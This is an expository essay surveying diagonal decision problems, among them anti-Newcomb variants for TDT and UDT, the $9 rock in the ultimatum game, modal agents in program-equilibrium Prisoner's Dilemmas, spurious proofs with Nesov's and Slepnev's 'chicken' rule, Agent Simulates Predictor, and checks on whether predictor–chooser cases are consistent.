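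drnickbone had reservations about this escape. Variants of TDT that distinguish themselves from one another might end up cooperating only with exact copies. And if Omega simulates Bob, it is Bob who loses. Omega could also withhold the simulated program's code and say only how it chose the program, in which case neither Alice nor Bob could rule out being the one it simulated.

Another variant removes even the appearance of singling out TDT. A commenter traced it to drnickbone's follow-up post, *Sneaky strategies for TDT*. Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent, and fills the opaque box according to what that agent does. The average payoff to a follower of either theory then depends on what both theories recommend:

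| | The other theory takes one box | The other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Her theory takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Her theory takes both boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

TDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both, so the TDT agent averages $500,000 and the CDT agent $501,000. Although the CDT agent comes out $1,000 ahead, another commenter called her choice a mistake that costs her less than it costs the TDT agent. A theory's followers average $499,000 more if it recommends one box, whatever the other theory recommends. If CDT had recommended one box, the CDT agent would have received $1,000,000.

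### If Omega simulates the correct theory

A later LessWrong post, *Identity and quining in UDT* (2015), uses the same set-up with UDT in place of TDT. In its "anti-Newcomb problem", Omega fills the boxes according to what a UDT agent would do in the player's place. A UDT agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while a CDT agent takes both and gets $1,001,000. Given the chance beforehand, the UDT agent would rewrite herself to take both. The post treats this as evidence of a flaw in UDT, since an agent that already used the right decision theory shouldn't want to replace it.

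The author then lets XDT stand for the correct decision theory, whatever that turns out to be, and has Omega simulate an XDT agent.

| | Opaque box holds | XDT's follower gets | The most any agent can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| XDT takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| XDT takes both boxes | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The correct theory can make its followers rich or ensure that nobody does better than them, but not both. The author expects its followers to take both boxes and leave with $1,000. A commenter called Manfred thought they should take the million because it is more than $1,000.

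The post's argument depends on considering whoever builds the agent, called the precursor. On this view, a correct theory is one that a rational precursor would build into an agent, because no other theory would earn more in that agent's place. If XDT takes one box, the opaque box is full and a precursor would do better to build an agent that takes both, so XDT fails the definition. If XDT takes both, the opaque box is empty and no other agent would earn more. Only taking both therefore fits the definition, and the precursor cannot change what XDT recommends.

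Manfred objected that this begs the question. The author counts the payoffs as $1,000 for taking both boxes and nothing for taking one, which already assumes that XDT takes both. An XDT agent's decision determines what Omega puts in the box, so she is choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. He granted that she loses in one sense whatever she does, since she either earns less than a CDT agent would or turns down $1,000,000 for $1,000. He thought they agreed that a correct theory is one worth building, but that the author was looking for the fixed point of a process while he was looking for a maximum.

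The author and Manfred seem to differ in that the author treats XDT's recommendation as a fact and asks for the best response to it, while Manfred asks which recommendation it would be best for XDT to make. Causal theorists and one-boxers disagree about Newcomb's problem in much the same way, except that here the disagreement is about which theory to choose. Each standard gives a consistent answer, so the anti-Newcomb problem can't show which standard is right.

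Skalse's boxes have no such fixed point. The best response is to take the opaque box if XDT permits only the transparent one, and the transparent box if XDT permits the opaque one. A theory can avoid being beaten in the anti-Newcomb problem by settling for $1,000, but no recommendation by XDT avoids this in DP(XDT).

### Identifying an agent by its origin

According to the same post, UDT goes wrong in the anti-Newcomb problem because the agent identifies herself by her source code, which a program can refer to using a technique called quining. She assumes her decision affects every place where that code is running. Omega's simulation runs it, so she treats the simulation's choice as hers, even though Omega would have simulated a UDT agent whoever was playing.

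The author proposes that an agent should identify herself by her origin instead. In place of asking what would follow if her code behaved in a certain way, she asks what would follow if her precursor had built an agent that behaved that way. In rough notation, with f for a plan covering every possible input, the two rules are:

```
UDT:     pick the f with the highest E[utility | my source code computes f]
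Repair:  pick the f with the highest E[utility | my precursor built a program that computes f]
```

Under the second rule, the anti-Newcomb problem is easy. Omega's simulated UDT agent would act the same way whatever the precursor had built. It takes one box, so Omega provides the million, and the repaired agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

The repaired rule can still fail if Omega simulates an agent that uses it. An agent with enough computing power may suspect, correctly, that her precursor built something that reasons by this rule. Imagining that what the precursor built takes one box is then evidence that the rule recommends one-boxing, and so that the simulation took one box too. For some settings, this leads her back to one-boxing, which the repair was supposed to prevent. The author therefore has her imagine that the precursor built a lookup table, which is a list that pairs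 every possible input with a response. A list doesn't reason, so imagining one that takes one box gives her no evidence about what the rule recommends.

A complete list would be astronomically long, so the author replaces it with ordinary programs that run under a time limit. The agent spends part of her time searching for the best program and the rest running it on her input. This is wasteful, because she ignores her actual situation during the search. It is also unrealistic to expect a human programmer to write a formal model of herself into the machine, and the author leaves that problem for a later post.

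Commenters worried that the repair would cause problems elsewhere. Recognising their own code helps two copies of an agent cooperate when both could gain from it, and one commenter thought that agents who identified themselves by origin would lose this ability. The author replied that two such agents would still cooperate if their precursors were in symmetrical positions, because whatever one precursor builds, the other builds too. They would not always cooperate with a copy that existed by coincidence, but the author thought a rational precursor wouldn't want them to.

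Wei Dai raised a more technical difficulty. An agent with more computing power than her precursor could simulate it and find out exactly what it built. She would then have to work out what to expect if it had built something else, even though she would know it hadn't. The author suggested that she estimate the probabilities using only as much computing power as the precursor had, but said this needed more thought.

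### A rock that demands $9

The setter can also put a follower of XDT into the problem as an opponent. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, another LessWrong post, does this with a symmetrical version of the ultimatum game. Two players each name a whole number of dollars, with a minimum of $1. If the amounts total $10 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

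The opponent follows a logical decision theory (LDT). According to the post, a CDT agent gets only $1 from this opponent, who demands $9 and knows that the CDT agent will settle for what is left. When two LDT agents meet, neither has an advantage and there is at most $10 to share, so each averages at most $5. A rock with "$9" painted on it does better than either agent. The opponent can see that the $9 demand won't change, so it asks for $1 and the rock "gets" $9.

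An LDT agent can't profit by copying the rock. If she resolves to demand $9, or builds a robot that always does, her opponent sees that she did this to get more money and refuses to give in. The opponent gives up the $9 only to a rock that nobody put there for that purpose.

The post's general argument covers any agent X and doesn't depend on the details of LDT. It considers what X does when it plays against the rock:

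- If X always asks for $1, the setter makes X the opponent. An agent of type X then plays its own double and averages at most $5, while the rock in its place would get $9.
- If X sometimes asks for more than $1, the setter makes the rock the opponent. X gets nothing whenever it asks for more, so it averages less than $1, while a rock marked "$1" would get $1 every time.

This argument is more convincing when the opponent is the rock than when it is X. The rock treats everyone alike, so an agent that turns down the dollar gives up money for nothing. X inspects the actual decision-maker, which the setter in Skalse's problem never does, and the outcome depends on X treating a rock differently from an agent. One commenter objected that this makes the game unfair, because an agent's payoff depends on how she makes decisions as well as on what she does. The post's author replied that it would be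 odd to praise LDT as the best theory for fair problems if a game against an LDT agent doesn't count as fair.

The same commenter argued that the rock's success is irrelevant to anyone deciding what sort of agent to build. A rock built to exploit LDT agents would average slightly less than $5, because an LDT agent can give in to the $9 demand slightly less than five times in nine, so that demanding $9 pays no better than asking for a fair share. When discussing such mixed responses, the author pointed to the other half of the general argument. An agent that responds this way to every rock averages about 56 cents against a rock that nobody built to exploit it, when it could have had a dollar by always giving in.

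Another commenter asked who had painted the rock. If nobody did, the rock has no preferences and gains nothing by "winning". If somebody did, the game began when that person set out to manipulate the LDT agent. This is a good reason not to call the rock rational, although the post does. But the comparison still works with a person in place of the rock, as long as that person demands $9 without thinking and the opponent treats them as it would treat the rock.

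Several readers regarded the result as a "no free lunch" theorem, like those in learning theory showing that no method is best for every task. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) makes the same comparison for its own theorem that no decision algorithm always meets a certain standard of optimality. The post's author agreed with the label but was arguing more specifically against some people's assumption that an LDT agent could never regret her theory, because she could always imitate whichever agent the environment favoured. Imitation doesn't help her against an opponent who can tell it from the original.

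### Programs that punish one program

Such opponents are easy to write down in games between programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The players here are programs, and each can read the other's source code before it moves.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives a short proof that for every program X, there is an opponent against which some other program does better. Let Y be a program that cooperates with every program except X. X can get at most 1 against Y, while any other program that defects against Y gets 3. An opponent can just as easily reward or punish any other feature of a program's code.

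Y is fragile because it depends on recognising the exact text of a program. Economists and game theorists had already studied the reverse case, a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everyone else. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces it back to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes the other defect. X could likewise escape Y's punishment by adding a comment to its own code.

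Barasz and colleagues therefore also looked at programs that can't react to the text. Their "modal agents" act only on what they can prove about how an opponent behaves towards them and towards certain simpler programs. They treat two opponents that provably behave alike the same way, even if the opponents' code differs. FairBot, for example, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. This lets PrudentBot exploit programs that cooperate with everyone.

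Punishment is still possible among modal agents. If two of them behave differently towards at least one other modal agent, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Cooperating with DefectBot is a pure loss, and PrudentBot doesn't do it. So TrollBot and PrudentBot defect against each other and get 1 each, while a program that cooperates with everybody gets 2 from TrollBot. Adding a comment to PrudentBot's code wouldn't change its result, because TrollBot responds to how PrudentBot would act against DefectBot, which is a different game from the one they are playing.

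A modal agent can also fall short against an opponent that doesn't reward bad play. WaitFairBot is a family of programs that resemble FairBot but reason from stronger assumptions, whose strength is set by a number K. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough, because a modal agent has only finite predictive power.

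Barasz and colleagues saw some hope of finding a best program. They thought PrudentBot might be good enough against the modal agents one would expect to meet, which either ignore predictions or respond to them in some meaningful way. They did not expect anything like TrollBot to arise naturally, but had no formal way to justify excluding it.

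## Decision-makers that act against predictions of themselves

A diagonal step can also protect the agent that contains it. FairBot and PrudentBot choose by searching for proofs, and a program could make all its decisions this way, by trying to prove what it would get from each available act and then taking the act with the best proven result. Several writers on LessWrong have used this design to turn UDT into a definite algorithm. The design can fail even when there is no opponent. If the agent can prove that it will not take some act, it can prove anything about what would follow from that act, and it may then base its decision on a worthless proof. One fix is a diagonal step that makes the agent take any act it proves it will not take.

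### How a valid proof can mislead

The flaw is easiest to see with Newcomb's problem written as a program. In this version, adapted from Nesov's 2012 post, the agent outputs 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both:

```
world():
    if agent() = 1:  opaque = 1,000,000
    else:            opaque = 0
    if agent() = 1:  return opaque
    else:            return opaque + 1,000
```

The program runs the agent twice, once for the prediction and once for the actual choice. Let A be the agent's output and U the payoff. Two statements follow from these lines alone, however the agent works inside:

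```
(a)  A = 1 ⇒ U = 1,000,000
(b)  A = 2 ⇒ U = 1,000
```

An agent that proves both and compares them takes one box. But in ordinary logic "P ⇒ Q" excludes only the case where P is true and Q is false, so it holds whenever P is false. If the agent in fact takes both boxes, A = 1 is false and this statement is true as well:

```
(c)  A = 1 ⇒ U = 0
```

Suppose the agent's search reaches proofs of (c) and (b) before (a). Taking both boxes then looks $1,000 better, so the agent takes both, which makes A = 1 false and (c) true. The agent has made no logical error and believes nothing false, yet it leaves with $1,000 when it could have had $1,000,000. A proof like that of (c) is usually called "spurious". It is valid but doesn't help the agent choose, since (c) is true only because the agent doesn't take one box.

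*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) constructs a search that finds a spurious proof in time for the agent to act on it. Act 1 pays $5 and any other act pays $10. The agent receives a proof from a separate search program and, if the proof is valid and shows that some act is best, takes that act. The search program looks only for a proof of statement X: "If the agent takes act 1, it gets $5, and if it does not, it gets at most $5."

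If X has a proof, the search program will find it, and the agent will take act 1 and get $5. The first half of X is then true, and the second half is true because its condition is false. So if X is provable, X is true. The proof system can prove this too, and by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if X is provable, then X" can also prove X. The search program therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent settles for $5.

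The search program in this example is malicious, but the post points out that the same thing could happen by accident. Suppose the $10 payoff takes a very long time to compute. The proof that act 1 is a mistake has to include that computation, while the proof of X can leave it out. A search that started with the acts likely to have short proofs could then find the proof of X first.

### Playing chicken with the proof system

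In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Vladimir Slepnev described a remedy that he credited to Nesov and himself. The agent can use an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly determines whether a formal system S proves a given statement. S could be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

```
agent():
    for each act a:
        if S proves "A ≠ a", do a
    for each act a:
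        find a payoff u such that S proves "A = a ⇒ U = u"
        (if there is none, give up)
    do the act with the highest u
```

The first loop is the diagonal step, which Slepnev called playing chicken with the universe. It works like the walker's rule against the careful logician. If S proved that the agent will not take some act, the agent would take it, so a sound S can't prove this about any act. With only two acts available, proving that the agent will take one would also prove that it won't take the other, so S can't prove which act the agent will choose either. The agent never has to carry out the first loop's instruction, because its presence in the program is enough to prevent these proofs.

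This also rules out (c). S proves (a), so if it also proved (c), it would prove that A = 1 implies two different payoffs. S could then prove that A ≠ 1, which we have just shown it cannot do. So $1,000,000 and $1,000 are the only payoffs that S assigns to the two acts, and the agent takes one box.

We can predict the agent's choice and S can't, because our argument assumes that S is sound, which S can't prove. The agent is therefore diagonal only relative to S, the system it reasons with, and anyone who trusts S can work out what the agent will do.

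An earlier post, *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), describes an agent that does not know its own decision. The agent can prove (b), although it will in fact take one box and the payoff will not be $1,000. But it can't derive a contradiction from A = 2, so (b) seems to it to describe something that could happen. It can then compare its acts as a person weighing options does, even though only one of them is logically possible.

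The group working on this also considered giving the agent a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no act would be impossible. Slepnev objected that the agent's copies would have to share their random results, which is unrealistic in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The order of a search can also contain an implicit diagonal step. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a version of UDT that first looks for an act that provably leads to the best outcome, then for one that provably leads to the second best, and so on. It takes the first act it finds. If it chose an act because of a proof in arithmetic that it would not take that act, it would then take the act, and arithmetic would have a false theorem. So an agent that runs this search on its own options can't be misled by such a proof.

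The protection disappears when the search evaluates another program's options. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", where the payoffs are 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". Arithmetic proves that the program will not output "Med", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Med", the payoff is 3. The search may therefore recommend "Med" as the program's best choice. The program still outputs "Low", so the proof that it will not output "Med" remains valid. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it makes any more sense to talk about what such a program "could" have done than about what a rock with "Low" written on it could have done.

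Even when an agent's decision is unprovable, a proof about an act it doesn't take can be misleading. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, act 2 pays 5, while act 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes act 1 only if arithmetic proves that doing so would pay 10. Since we have every reason to think that arithmetic is consistent, act 1 ought to be worth 10, but arithmetic proves that it would pay 0:

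- Suppose the agent takes act 1. Then arithmetic proves that act 1 would pay 10.
- By checking that proof, arithmetic can also prove that the agent takes act 1. It therefore proves that the payoff is 10, and so that arithmetic is consistent.
- By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So arithmetic is inconsistent and the payoff is 0.

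The agent takes act 2 and gets 5. Nothing in this proof shows that the agent will avoid act 1, and consistent arithmetic can't prove that here. The proof is also short, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify an act's real consequences by how easily they can be proved.

### Doing without the oracle

A real program has no oracle, and if it halts, its proof system can always prove what it does by going through the run step by step. The most the agent can hope for is not to find such a proof before it decides. Nesov's finite version of the diagonal step achieves this by having the agent go through all proofs in order of length. It uses three numbers:

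- L is a length that covers the proofs of (a) and (b).
- N is the number of steps the search takes to get through every proof of length L or less.
- M is a larger number of steps, enough to get through every proof up to slightly more than twice L.

Suppose first that the agent searches for N steps and acts against any prediction of its own choice that it finds. If the system is sound, the agent will find none, for the same reason as before. By the end of the N steps, the agent has found (a) and (b) and can decide. To show that it will not also find (c), Nesov extends this period to M steps. If (c) had a proof of length L or less, the agent could combine it with the proof of (a) to prove that A ≠ 1, and the combined proof would be only a little longer than 2L. The agent would find this proof within M steps and take one box, so the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system can't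 do that, so (c) has no proof of length L or less, and the agent takes one box.

The commenter endoself pointed out that the guarded period is part of the agent's own program. Lengthening it changes the program, which may lengthen the proofs about the agent and so increase L. The guarded period would then have to be longer still, and for some agents no length may be enough. Nesov agreed that this could happen. It doesn't happen in the example, because the proofs of (a) and (b) don't depend on the agent's internal workings, but in general the designer needs a value of L that is still large enough after M is written into the program.

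The difficulty is easy to see when a proof has to quote the agent's program in full, including M. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so M is exponential in L. Writing M in ordinary digits may take about as much space as a proof of length 2L, in which case any proof that quotes it that way is longer than L. A compact expression for M, such as a tower of powers, would avoid this particular problem.

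*A model of UDT without proof limits*, posted eleven days after Nesov's piece, removes the need to know L in advance. The agent searches until it has found a payoff for every act, then sets L to the length of the longest proof it used. Next, it checks all proofs up to a much greater length, such as 10^L. If one shows that it will not take some act, it takes that act, which is the diagonal step. Otherwise it takes the act with the highest payoff it found. If one of the payoffs came from a worthless proof, the longer search should also find the genuine proof, and the two together would trigger the diagonal step. The post quotes Nesov's description of the agent as accepting the first argument it meets and then having to "actively defend it against any close competition".

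This agent can still go wrong if a worthless proof is exponentially shorter than the genuine one. The guarantee also depends on how the problem is written, since two programs that always return the same payoff may need proofs of very different lengths.

### What the agent can still predict

An agent needs to predict something about its situation to have a basis for choosing. The diagonal step stops it from proving "I will take one box", but it can still prove "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000", so it can predict the payoff of a choice without predicting which choice it will make.

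In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can cooperate if it proves that its opponent will match its move. Nesov notes that making all decisions unpredictable would therefore hurt both players. A diagonal step only prevents an unconditional proof that the agent will cooperate, and the conditional statements that make cooperation possible can remain provable. Slepnev considered the oracle version easy for two identical agents with identical payoffs and moderately difficult for different programs, but he said there was "no foothold at all" for different payoffs.

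### Agent Simulates Predictor

So far the agent has guarded against knowing too much about itself, but it can also know too much about someone else. The philosopher and computer scientist Gary Drescher described a variant of Newcomb's problem, now called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the predictor is much weaker than the agent. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor completely.

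Suppose the agent runs this simulation before it chooses. It finds out whether the opaque box is full, and then treats the answer as fixed whichever act it considers. Both boxes are worth $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, so it takes both. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but it knows that the agent will simulate it, and can infer that the agent will take both boxes. It leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that had to decide without knowing the prediction could have taken one box and received $1,000,000, provided the predictor could foresee that choice.

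The agent's computing power has led it to reason like a CDT agent, because once it has calculated the prediction separately, it no longer sees that the prediction depends on the output of its own procedure.

Soares and Fallenstein give a similar example, taken from Slepnev. It is essentially the earlier game of dividing $10, with a human in place of the rock. The human can't simulate the UDT agent but has heard that it is an excellent predictor, so he asks for $9. The agent foresees this and asks for $1. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction makes an agent poorer.

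*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) makes Drescher's problem exact by giving one party more computing power and the other stronger axioms. The weaker axioms are those of Peano arithmetic, and the stronger are ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The predictor fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent looks first for an act that provably pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and so on down.

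| | Predictor searches | Agent searches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | All proofs in arithmetic | ZFC proofs up to a length limit | One box, $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | ZFC proofs up to a length limit | All proofs in arithmetic | Both boxes, $1,000 |

In the first case, the agent can't follow the predictor's whole search, but it knows that whatever the predictor proves is true. It can prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000, and it finds no proof that any act pays more. In the second case, the agent can check every step of the predictor's search, so it can prove what the prediction is, but it can't prove that the predictor's axioms are reliable. If the prediction were one-boxing, the agent could prove by arithmetic that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and it would take both. If the prediction were two-boxing, the agent would take both for $1,000,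 the best payoff it could prove. The predictor can quickly prove that the agent takes both boxes either way, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

One commenter said that two-boxing might be right in the second case, since the agent has no proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent, but still found it worrying that the agent could prove that one-boxing would pay nothing and could not prove that it would pay $1,000,000. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* gets the same pair of results with oracles instead of the length limits.

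### Nesov's proposal and two objections

Nesov suggested that the agent could use a diagonal step against its own knowledge of the predictor. In his version, the weak predictor tries to prove that the agent takes one box, and predicts two-boxing if it fails. A prediction of one-boxing is then correct by construction. The agent has an extra rule that if it proves, within the first M steps of its reasoning, that the predictor will predict one-boxing, it takes both boxes.

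The same argument supports the rule. If the agent proved within M steps that the prediction is one-boxing, it would take both boxes, but the predictor would have proved that the agent takes one. This can't happen if the proof systems are sound, so the agent doesn't find such a proof. Nesov hoped that this would leave the agent simple enough for the predictor to understand. The agent would still have to establish that the predictor will predict one-boxing if the agent takes one box.

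Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply predict that such an agent takes both boxes. Nesov replied that the agent was not supposed to infer the prediction unconditionally. Wei Dai wrote that neither he nor Slepnev understood this answer. He argued that if the predictor outputs "one-box", running it step by step gives a proof of that output, with a length proportional to the predictor's running time. An agent that goes through all proofs up to a sufficient length must find this proof and will then take both boxes, so the predictor can't have output "one-box".

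Nesov answered that the agent stops before it gets that far. M is very small compared with what the agent could do, and the agent decides as soon as it finds the conditional proof, without completing a simulation of the predictor. This meets the objection for an agent that does stop early, but such an agent must think for long enough to see that the prediction will match its choice, and still stop soon enough for a weak predictor to prove what it does. Nesov did not prove that any stopping point meets both conditions.

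Wei Dai's other objection was that the agent needs some way of knowing which parts of the world to make unpredictable. He thought this could be fatal to the approach and was surprised that Nesov had not listed it as an open problem. Nesov said he had collected several uses of one trick and was not offering a complete decision algorithm. He suggested that an agent should perhaps make all kinds of facts unpredictable, provided it can still predict them given its own act.

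The diagonal step doesn't seem to work for every fact. It works on the predictor because taking both boxes would make a prediction of one-boxing false. Suppose an agent adopted the rule "if I prove that it will rain tomorrow, I will leave my umbrella at home". Leaving the umbrella doesn't stop the rain, so the agent can still find the proof and get wet. To use such a rule safely, the agent must already know which facts depend on its decision, and finding that out is a large part of the problem these algorithms are supposed to solve.

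The first open problem on Nesov's list was to formalise his analysis and prove that the agent and the predictor both settle on one-boxing. The later formal work described here doesn't supply that proof. When a commenter asked whether the agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits* might win in Agent Simulates Predictor, the reply was that an existing proof showed it would fail, though a different algorithm might succeed. The agents in the 2015 models lack Nesov's extra rule, so the failure in the second case doesn't refute his proposal. In the first case, the agent succeeds because it trusts the predictor's axioms.

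## How to check that a diagonal case is possible

A diagonal case can easily describe a predictor, a decision-maker and an opponent that could not all exist together. A loss in such a case would not count against a decision theory, because it could never happen. One way to check a case is to treat each party as a program and ask whether the programs finish in time, what each can learn about the others, and whether any set of outputs meets all the case's conditions.

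### Whether every simulation finishes

In *Problematic Problems for TDT*, Omega announces that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem. Several commenters thought this made no sense. One argued that if Omega is always truthful, it must have said the same to the simulated agent, so there must have been an earlier simulation, and another before that. A second commenter doubted that anyone could tell from the English description whether the problem has a solution. This commenter pointed out that Gödel could not just assume that a proof system can express statements about itself and had to construct a way to express them.

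The replies in the thread meet most of this. The simulated agent only has to choose, and Omega never pays her. It therefore doesn't matter what her boxes contain, and Omega doesn't need a second simulation to fill them. One commenter offered to take any agent written as a program and supply a program for Omega and the boxes. In outline, it might look like this:

```
omega(agent):
    choice = agent(announcement)
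    if choice = "one box":  opaque = 1,000,000
    else:                   opaque = 0
```

The announcement is a piece of text that the simulated agent reads first and the real agent reads later. There is one simulation, and it ends when the simulated agent chooses.

The simulated agent still reads about an earlier simulation that never took place, so Omega's statement to it is false. A commenter suggested that Omega could instead say that either it has simulated a TDT agent or the listener is that simulation. This is true for both the simulated agent and the real one, and a TDT agent will still take one box.

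The same program fails with a different decision-maker, one who runs Omega's program to find out what is in the opaque box. Omega's program runs hers, which runs Omega's again, and neither ever produces an answer. So the setter has to check each decision-maker as well as the predictor. In the post's ten-box problem, Omega puts the prize in the box that a simulated agent is least likely to take. One commenter thought that a CDT agent facing the version built against CDT would never finish working out what the simulation does.

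Another commenter proposed a reading without any regress, in which Omega simulates a TDT agent facing the ordinary Newcomb's problem. This case is certainly possible, but it is no longer a difficulty for TDT, because the real agent can see that her problem differs from the simulated one, infer that the simulated agent took one box, and take both boxes.

### Whether both parties have enough time

A calculation that would eventually finish may still take too long. Lewis and Richardson raised this objection to Scriven, whose contrary chooser repeats the predictor's calculation and then does something other than what it predicts. Scriven assumes that the chooser knows what information the predictor has and has time to work out what follows from it. Lewis and Richardson point out that the predictor must have time to finish too, or its failure shows only that it was too slow. They use the name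 "Compatibility Premise" for the assumption that both can finish.

The premise is false if each party can only work by running the other's calculation step by step. Suppose the predictor can carry out P steps and the chooser C steps. The predictor can follow the chooser to the end only if P is at least C. But the chooser has to run the predictor's calculation and then reverse the answer, which requires C to be at least P + 1. These conditions can't both hold. Lewis and Richardson don't commit to this model, but they find no reason to accept the premise, and they treat Scriven's surprising conclusion as a reason to reject it.

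| | Chooser finishes | Chooser does not finish |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor finishes | Prediction fails (possible only if the premise is true) | Prediction succeeds |
| Predictor does not finish | Predictor can only guess, and the chooser avoids the guess | One guess against another |

It is easy to accidentally accept the premise that a chooser and a predictor can both have enough time to finish. For any given chooser, some possible predictor has enough time, and for any given predictor, some possible chooser does, but it doesn't follow that some pair could both finish against each other. Lewis and Richardson compare this to an arms race, where there may be no pair of arsenals that would satisfy both countries at once. Giving the chooser unlimited time doesn't help, because the predictor could have it too, and then neither would ever stop unless the premise is true.

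The builder of a diagonal case can accept all of this, because the case requires only what Lewis and Richardson grant, that for any predictor there is some chooser it can't predict. Suppose the guesser at the fork must write down a guess by noon, and the walker has until evening to choose a path. The guesser's procedure stops at noon with whatever answer it has reached, even if it hasn't finished predicting the walker. In the afternoon the walker reruns the procedure and takes the other path, so the guess is wrong.

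The case fails if the agent and the predictor must both commit at noon, their computers are equally fast, and the agent can only rerun the predictor's procedure from the beginning. By the time he has her answer, he has no time left to act on it. The case would work if he had a shortcut to her answer, just as the weak predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent instead of a full simulation.

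The predictor also needs to know what the chooser knows. Scriven concedes that a predictor with secret information about the chooser may succeed, because the chooser will be repeating the wrong calculation. He advises such a predictor to save the information until there is a lot to gain, since using it tends to reveal it. Anyone who builds a case with a reliable diagonal opponent therefore has to explain how the opponent knows the decision-maker's reasoning, including anything she has recently learned.

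### Whether the agent sees the prediction

Ismael's light box contradicts whatever prediction someone feeds it, so computing the prediction faster doesn't help. A predictor can still be right if it keeps its prediction from the box.

People can reveal a prediction without announcing it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer refuses to sell a driver collision cover because of his record. The driver infers that the insurer expects him to have another accident, takes more care, and proves the insurer wrong. Anyone setting up a diagonal case therefore has to consider everything the decision-maker can observe, including the opponent's behaviour.

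Newcomb's problem with an opaque box is possible for any decision-maker whose choice a perfect predictor can work out. But if both boxes are transparent, it is impossible for a decision-maker who takes both if she sees the million and only the empty box if she doesn't. The predictor is wrong whether it predicts one box and supplies the million or predicts two and leaves the box empty. The setter can repair the case by having the predictor supply the million only if she would take one box on seeing it. She would take both, so the predictor leaves the box empty. The case is now consistent, and she takes the empty box and gets nothing.

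Philosophers have mostly discussed such devices for what they might show about determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of every object and every force in nature, and could therefore predict the whole future. Scriven concluded that either determinism is false or it does not make everything predictable, even in principle. He favoured the second, since a contrary chooser's act can be explained exactly afterwards even if nobody could have predicted it. Lewis and Richardson rejected his argument, because any failure of prediction he could demonstrate might be due to a limit on calculation that a better predictor would not have.

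Ismael agrees with Scriven that determinism does not guarantee a perfect predictor inside the world, but gives different reasons. In Newtonian physics, the past fixes the future only if we include the whole state of the universe. However many events a predictor records, it can't establish that the list is complete, and something missing from it might still interfere. Special relativity makes the difficulty clearer, because nothing travels faster than light and so an event tomorrow can depend on influences that can't reach anyone today.

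Even a predictor with all the relevant information about the past would have trouble with the light box. Its prediction helps cause what the box does, so it would first have to predict its own prediction. It would then have to change that prediction, and then predict the change. An observer outside the universe would not have this problem, because its calculations would not affect anything inside the universe. In the talk *Laplace Meets Gödel*, Ismael (2024) extended the conclusion to every physical theory.

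Garrett and Joaquin (2021) reply in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability* that we can solve the puzzle without denying that a perfect predictor is possible. They consider someone who claims to predict correctly that you will have eggs for breakfast, and adds that hearing the prediction will make you choose something else. This claim is incoherent, even though it involves neither determinism nor a perfect predictor. That seems to be enough for checking a decision problem. The perfect predictor might exist, and the light box certainly could, but there is no possible case in which the predictor tells a working light box the truth about its next flash. Ismael's arguments from physics bear on the separate question of whether Laplace's intelligence could be part of the universe.

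### Whether any outcome is consistent

The most general check is to write down how each party responds to the others and look for an outcome that fits every response. There may be none, one, or several. Ismael illustrates the first and last of these possibilities with questions to a would-be perfect predictor that answers on a screen. Neither "yes" nor "no" is a correct answer to "Is the answer about to appear 'no'?", but either would be correct if we asked whether the answer about to appear is "yes".

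Voters' reactions to a published election forecast can make an accurate forecast impossible. But the economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish an exact forecast that comes true even though voters react to it. Suppose a candidate's vote share is 65% minus a quarter of the share forecast for her. If the pollster forecasts 52%, she loses 13 points and gets 52%.

Scriven replied that this can fail if voters react suddenly when the forecast winner changes. Suppose 52% of voters support the candidate, but 5% of voters will switch from her to her rival if the pollster forecasts that she will win. If he forecasts more than 50%, she gets 47%. If he forecasts 50% or less, nobody switches and she gets 52%. Either way, the forecast is wrong. If only 1% of voters would switch, a forecast of 51% would be correct.

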